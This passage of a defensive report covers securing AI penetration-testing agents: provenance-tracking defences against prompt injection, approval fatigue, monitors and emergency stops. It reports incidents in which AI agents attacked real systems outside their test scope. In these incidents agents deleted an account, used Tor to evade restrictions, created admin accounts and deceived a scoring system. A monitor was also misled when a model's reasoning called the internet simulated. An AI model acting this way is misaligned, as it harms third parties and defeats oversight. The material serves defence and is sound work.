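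The rule about keys is hard to apply to the test accounts, because the worker has to log in to the staging site. The simplest solution is a password that works only there and expires after the test. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes another approach, where the agent handles only a reference number for a protected value. A trusted program outside the agent substitutes the real value when it carries out an approved request. It also checks that the request is exactly the one the policy approved, so changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval. The login form must still receive the real password, so this approach protects the password from the agent but not from a hostile site.

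Resetting the worker after every test is not enough without the other rules. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that operators did this, even where a system's documentation didn't mention it, and found that an attacker could still keep a reliable foothold in 10 of the 12 systems by changing something outside the worker. The researchers also know of no reliable automatic check for text planted in an agent's long-term memory, and suggest sharing as little memory as possible between tests.

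Poor separation is common in other agents too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular general-purpose agents, including one designed for security. All four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed outside input, so an attacker who takes over that code may also be able to bypass the permissions. Much of the remedy already exists, because operating systems have long kept these functions apart.

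Pasquini and colleagues do not report building or testing their full architecture. Their result for Strix comes closest to a test. It was the only one of the 12 systems in which they found no reliable way to reach secrets, keep a foothold or compromise the host. This suggests that a popular tool can contain most of the damage, but Strix does not implement their design. An attacker could still use its worker against outside targets, which is the risk that matters most to third parties. A proper test would require building the architecture, giving an independent team control of the worker and measuring what the team could reach.

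### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The limits described so far apply to every call of a given kind. An operator can be more selective by considering where the values in a call came from. For example, a request may look ordinary but contain an address taken from the false settings page, which an attacker could control.

CaMeL is the best-known system built on this idea. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a simple office task, in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting. CaMeL handles the task in four steps:

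1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program. The plan is to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. The model finishes the plan before any part of the system reads the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and tags them with their source and with the people who may read them.
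3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the address. The interpreter stores the answer as a value and gives it the tags of the messages it came from.
4. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags. It returns "allow" or "deny" along with a reason.

An attacker who plants an instruction in the channel can make the quarantined model return the wrong address but cannot add a step to the plan. The policy is meant to stop a message going to the wrong address, and might do so by requiring the address to come from a trusted source. But Bob's real address also comes from the channel, so this policy would block the legitimate message too.

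Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rules used by systems of this kind with labels. In the simplest version, each value is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. A value *z* made from *x* and *y* receives the label

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y,

which is U if either of the original labels is U. The decision to make a call also has a label, ℓ, which depends on what the planning model had read when it chose the call. The call may run only if

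ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*,

where π_f is the least trusted label that the policy accepts for the decision, and πᵢ is the least trusted label that it accepts for argument *i*. *SPA* (2026), which applies similar rules to agents that keep data between requests, points out that one insufficiently trusted argument is enough to block the call.

This approach works against deceptive evidence as well as prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on recognising either. The address from the settings page is untrusted however convincing the page looks. The approach doesn't protect against mistakes in trusted material, such as a wrong address in the operator's own list. Kolluri and colleagues also say their defence doesn't cover ordinary model errors, such as misreading the task.

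### Progent and PACE

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add to an existing agent. Its rules cover the names and arguments of tools but don't track where each value came from. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, including posting a summary on Slack. The policy lets the agent send Slack messages with any content, but only to the user's own account. When an injected instruction tells the agent to email the user's inbox to an attacker, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.

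A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to determine whether a new policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

In Progent, a new policy takes effect automatically if it is no more permissive than the old one. Otherwise it needs approval. This answers an objection in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The protection disappears if the operator approves every change, and a badly written first policy is still a risk.

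*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that, before each tool call, records where each argument came from and fixes the arguments so that nothing can change them after they are checked. One part of the system looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect and proposes a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call. Another part compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. Text that the model generates cannot add to those permissions.

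Li and colleagues prove security guarantees for a strict version of PACE, in which every cut stays in place. The version they tested can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorised its effects, so the guarantees don't cover that version.

### Security and completed tasks

Most published comparisons use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some material contains injected instructions. Ma and Schmid used it to compare several defences.

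| Defence on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Ma and Schmid developed SecureClaw, so they had a reason to want rival defences to look worse, and their main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model that may write poor plans. However, *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a different rival to CaMeL, reports similar results for CaMeL. On the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, with a utility score of 31.0% and an average of 26.6 seconds per run. Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3%, with a utility score of 95.1% and 4.3 seconds per run. CaMeL's design therefore probably does lower its completion rate, although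 a stronger model might reduce the effect.

Shi and colleagues report better figures for Progent than Ma and Schmid do. With GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Utility stayed about the same on both benchmarks. In these tests, every proposed policy change was approved, to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the reduction came from rules written before the agent had read anything hostile.

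Progent's results also depend heavily on the tasks. *Agent-Sentry* reports that Progent blocked 88.4% of attacks with 93.7% utility on one set of tasks, and 97.7% with 69.2% utility on another. An operator can't assume that figures for office tasks will carry over to a security test.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Utility fell by at most three percentage points compared with an unprotected agent. An adaptive attacker achieved none of 30 unauthorised goals, though at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as high as about 10%.

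Switching off parts of PACE in 1,167 paired cases showed that most of the security came from comparing a call's effects with the user's request, and less from tracking the path of the data. This is discouraging for penetration testing, because the comparison works best when the request is specific. For example, emailing a stranger is clearly not part of a request to summarise a document. But a request to find every flaw in a website covers many kinds of hostile action, so the system has to rely much more on a precise list of targets.

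### Why penetration tests pay more

According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. The program can contain branches and loops, but the privileged model has to write them before it sees any results. This suits a task like messaging Bob. But in a penetration test, an error message may reveal which database the site uses. That determines the next test, and the result of that test determines the one after. If each of six steps had five possible outcomes, a complete plan might have to cover 5⁶, or 15,625, paths.

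Label rules have a similar problem. Nearly all the page addresses, order numbers and field names that a tester works with come from the target, so they are untrusted. A policy that required trusted values everywhere would block almost every useful request.

Some systems let the planning model read untrusted material, then restrict what the model can do. Fides, developed by Microsoft researchers, hides tool results from the planner until it chooses to read them. Once it has read them, later consequential tool calls may need a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues built a version of Fides called Prudentia, whose planner takes the policies into account. In their tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia.

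Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on simulated websites. Those tasks don't require the agent to read other users' posts to decide what to do. In a penetration test, by contrast, most of the job is reading what the target returns.

Prudentia can reduce interruptions by asking a person to vouch for a piece of untrusted text. In one example, approving a ten-item to-do list once replaces ten separate approvals. This would be risky in a penetration test because the reviewer might vouch for a page that an attacker had planted.

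### Partial uses

An operator can get some of the benefit by controlling only the most dangerous arguments. ROPE, a defence described in *AutoDojo* (2026), tracks the origin of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content. Progent's Slack rule has a similar effect because it fixes the recipient but leaves the message unrestricted. In the shop's test, the operator would have to supply the server, the login and any email address in an order. The agent could take the page, the field and the test input from whatever it had found.

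This would stop the false settings page from redirecting an attack to the payment provider, without restricting how the agent tests the staging site. It wouldn't protect the staging site itself, because the unrestricted part of a request can still delete data or trigger a payment. For the server name, the firm could replace origin tracking with a typed argument that accepts only approved servers, which has the same effect and is simpler to check.

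Tracking origins is more useful for values that the agent has to pick up during the test, especially passwords. If the agent finds a password on the staging site, the orchestrator can tag it with that site and refuse to send it anywhere else. The agent can then try the password on staging but not on the live shop. The review of 111 studies recommended keeping a record of each credential's owner, and this tagging would enforce that record. The tag has to stay with the password when the agent copies or encodes it, which is difficult to guarantee. PACE recognises a fixed set of encodings but can miss a secret split into fragments.

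A firm can also take tools away after the agent reads untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system where a sub-agent keeps its tools but can use them only in ways the data's labels allow. In the shop's test, a sub-agent that had read a staging page could continue testing the staging site but could no longer change the scope, open earlier clients' reports or upload anything to a download site. This suits penetration testing better than CaMeL's fixed plan because the sub-agent can still follow up on what it finds.

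A fixed plan is more practical at the validation stage, when the agent already suspects a particular flaw. The firm could write a template for each type of flaw in advance and let the agent fill in only the page and the field. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks a plan of this kind before any of it runs. It uses temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. A clean-up rule for test accounts could be

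AG(*created* ⇒ AF *removed*),

which means that on every possible path, whenever the plan creates an account, it later removes it. If the check finds a path that breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan. The check establishes that the plan includes a removal step, but not that the site will carry it out.

These partial uses follow from how the systems work, but the studies behind them tested office assistants, web agents and similar software, and did not measure the effect on a penetration test. The most promising combination is probably free exploration with read-only tools, followed by short, fixed plans for the few tests that change data. A run can still fail after creating an account and before removing it, so someone has to notice the failure and remove the account.

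## Human approval, monitoring and stopping a run

Some decisions in a test depend on facts that the operator's software doesn't have. For example, only the shop can confirm that its staging site has moved to a new address. People can review only a limited number of tool calls carefully, so the operator has to decide which ones wait for a person's approval and leave the rest to automatic monitoring.

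### Which calls should wait, and what the reviewer needs

In the shop's test, the agent can read approved pages and alter test orders without approval, because its tools already limit the damage it can do. A person should approve any tool call that would change anything else, contact a host that isn't on the approved list, publish something or message someone. Publishing and messaging need particular care because they can affect people the testers didn't anticipate, as happened when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI.

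IANS likewise advises operators of AI testing agents to require human approval for high-impact steps. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have settled on a similar procedure. The agent pauses before a consequential action, and a person receives structured information about it. The agent continues only after an explicit decision, which the system records. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lets the person change the details of a call before it runs, so a reviewer at the security firm could cut a replay from 50 repeats to one instead of refusing it.

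Suppose the agent has read the false settings page and asks to test the payment provider's login form. The table compares a summary the agent might write with the information a reviewer needs.

| | Agent's summary | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The shop's test server | The server's full name and numerical address, its registered owner (the payment provider), and a note that it isn't on the approved list |
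| Effect | Check a login form | 20 login attempts, which could lock a real account and which the firm can't undo |
| Reason | Listed in the site's settings | A page on the staging site, which anyone in control of the site could have changed |

The orchestrator should take the facts in the right-hand column from its own records and the proxy's address lookup, because a misled agent will describe the server as part of the shop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests showing whether an action can be undone. The approval should cover only the exact call on the screen, so that any change to the call needs a new approval.

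Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much this kind of information helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the call approved 43%, and those who had the user's original instructions and a full log as well approved 32.5%.

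A fourth group saw the same facts as the group given the log, plus a statement of the combined effect of the pending action and the steps before it. This group approved 24% of the harmful requests. The difference from the log group could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer approvals to 4 more. The extra information also made people refuse more legitimate requests, 14% in the fourth group compared with 8% in the first.

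The combined effect matters because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence. The agent might copy customers' passwords into a file, then ask an hour later to upload that file to the security firm's own results server, which is normally fine. But the statement didn't help when several steps connected the earlier action to the request. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they had the log or the statement.

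### Approval fatigue

On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which would keep most people alert. In ordinary work harmful requests are rare, and reviewers get used to approving. They stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews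 calls in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Even so, the testers performed badly enough that having a person review every call seems to add very little. They refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

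Other studies report less extreme figures. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 actions (40%) that went beyond the task. Those who wrote their own permission rules beforehand stopped even fewer, so deciding in advance doesn't help by itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect.

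*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may repeatedly approve actions out of tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A product that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions the user never thought about.

An attacker can also cause reviewer fatigue. The Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A hostile target could presumably tire a testing agent's reviewers by presenting the agent with many leads that each need approval.

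*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them, rotating people between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. In the shop's test, the firm could occasionally insert a request aimed at a forbidden server. The orchestrator would never run this request, even if the reviewer approved it. The reviewer should not be someone whose deadline depends on finishing the test.

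### The review load of a long run

Suppose the agent makes 3,000 calls. Of these, 300 change data, and 60 fall outside the limits agreed beforehand. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description and 33.2 seconds with the combined effect. At those speeds, the reviewer would need the following time:

| Calls sent to the reviewer | Short description | Combined effect |
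|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 13.6 hours | 27.7 hours |
| The 300 that change data | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| The 60 outside agreed limits | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |

Reviewing every call properly would take more than three working days. The reviewer would see more than 50 prompts in the first half hour, and after 50 prompts Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If three of the 3,000 calls are harmful and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of refusing each, there is an 86% chance that all three go through.

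If the same three harmful calls are among the 60 and the reviewer refuses 76% of harmful requests, as the best-informed volunteers did, at least one of them still gets through 56% of the time. The reviewer would also refuse about eight legitimate calls. The 76% is probably optimistic for a real test, where harmful requests are much rarer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also concludes, from modelling rather than experiments with people, that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe.

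The firm can reduce the reviewer's load further by grouping calls. A reviewer could approve ten price changes on test orders as one plan that lists the orders and prices. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although many of the plan rejections may be about taste rather than safety. Requests that arrive overnight should stay blocked until someone answers, while the agent keeps reading approved pages.

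### Monitoring during a run and afterwards

Automatic monitoring has to cover the other 2,940 calls. A live monitor checks each call before the worker runs it and can block the call. A retrospective review examines transcripts or network logs later, too late to prevent harm, but it can cover the whole run at once and find incidents that a live monitor missed.

Before the 2026 incidents came to light, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a live classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a call, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of the exercise, because a monitor can't otherwise distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised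 ones.

Ending the task is safer than just refusing the call, because agents typically look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with auto mode's blocks in place, the model often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Auto mode lets the agent continue after a refusal, but asks the user to take over after three in a row or 20 in a session. For an agent equipped to attack other systems, one attempt on a forbidden host is enough reason to pause the run.

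### How monitors performed on the incidents

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July. It reports that the new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours seen in those incidents, but gives no rates. It built these monitors after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

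| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
| Retrospective monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident |

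The cyber classifiers' perfect result is of limited use because they would presumably stop an authorised test of the shop's staging site just as quickly. They are designed to stop people using Claude for hacking, and they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent reached the internet. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor the auto-mode classifier in its hacking evaluations because they flag so much.

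Auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. The internal model also rarely continued an attack after a block, but auto mode blocked few of its actions. Anthropic suggests this was because the attack looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

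The retrospective monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution, though. The monitor caught the internal model's incident only because that model eventually noticed the harm and described it. The tool calls and results alone raised no flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scoring system. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A monitor can therefore treat an agent's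 reasoning as grounds for suspicion, but should not clear a call because of it.

Before the monitor clears a call, it should compare the action and its destination with facts that the agent didn't supply. For the shop's test, these include the approved list, the address owners, the accounts issued for the test and the test order numbers. A monitor with the approved list doesn't need to judge whether the internet is real, because PyPI isn't on the list either way. Auto mode now runs a similar check on code uploads by looking up whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

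Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's calls, their effects and the origin of each file, but never reads the agent's account of its actions. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could also block calls, harmful effects fell from 43% to 5% of cases for one agent. These results come from office tasks. A monitor can also rely on incorrect information. In Anthropic's incidents, the evaluators wrongly believed the network was closed, and a monitor given the same assumption might have classified real addresses as simulated.

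### How long detection took

| Incident | Harmful activity | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic: earliest of the other runs | April | 24 July | About three months |
| OpenAI: first break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Eight to nine days |
| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

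Anthropic took a long time to find the incidents mostly because it had not been looking for them. Once it began its review, it found the first three by the next day.

AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The detection was partly luck, because an ordinary connection might not have stood out. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and AISI is now adding monitors that watch an evaluation as it runs.

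OpenAI had warnings well before 19 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software repository, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better detection would not have helped much on 27 June, because staff already knew the source of the scanning and did not stop the run.

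OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account fewer than 100 actions after finding the real company. Anthropic says the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If this one had about 2,000 actions, 100 actions would take between 30 minutes and 1.7 hours. A person who responds to an alert within an hour may still be too late, so a monitor has to block a deletion before it happens.

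### What a stop has to do

IANS recommends an emergency kill mechanism for testing agents. Stopping the model's loop is only part of the job, because a scan that the agent started earlier may keep running on the worker. A full stop has six parts:

1. **Cut the network.** Blocking the worker's traffic at the proxy stops every program on it at once, including any code an attacker has put there.
2. **End the processes.** This covers the orchestrator, the workers, background jobs and any other copies of the agent. OpenAI reported all versions of the model family behind the intrusion shut down by 23 July, then found one more still running and stopped it on 29 July.
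3. **Preserve the logs.** The operator should copy the logs and the worker's files to a place the agent can't write to before deleting anything. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files it had preserved, which helped it connect the two incidents.
4. **Revoke credentials.** The operator can cancel the accounts and keys it issued or that the agent created on its systems. Passwords that the agent found elsewhere belong to other people, and only they can change them.
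5. **Remove what the agent left behind.** OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used to exchange messages.
6. **Notify those affected.** They may need to change passwords or remove files that the operator can't reach.

If the clean-up is incomplete, the problem can start again. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI run found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access. The same could happen in the shop's test if the firm deletes its worker but leaves an uploaded script on the staging site.

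Notifying those affected can take longer than containing the incident. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after it identified its first incidents. The security firm can save time by collecting emergency contacts for the shop, its hosting company and its payment provider before the test starts. A notice should give the times, addresses and accounts involved so that the recipient can search its own logs. Hugging Face had already found one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation, which helped confirm where the intrusion came from.

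The affected organisation then has to repair its systems and investigate the incident. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It wanted to use commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours instead of days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.
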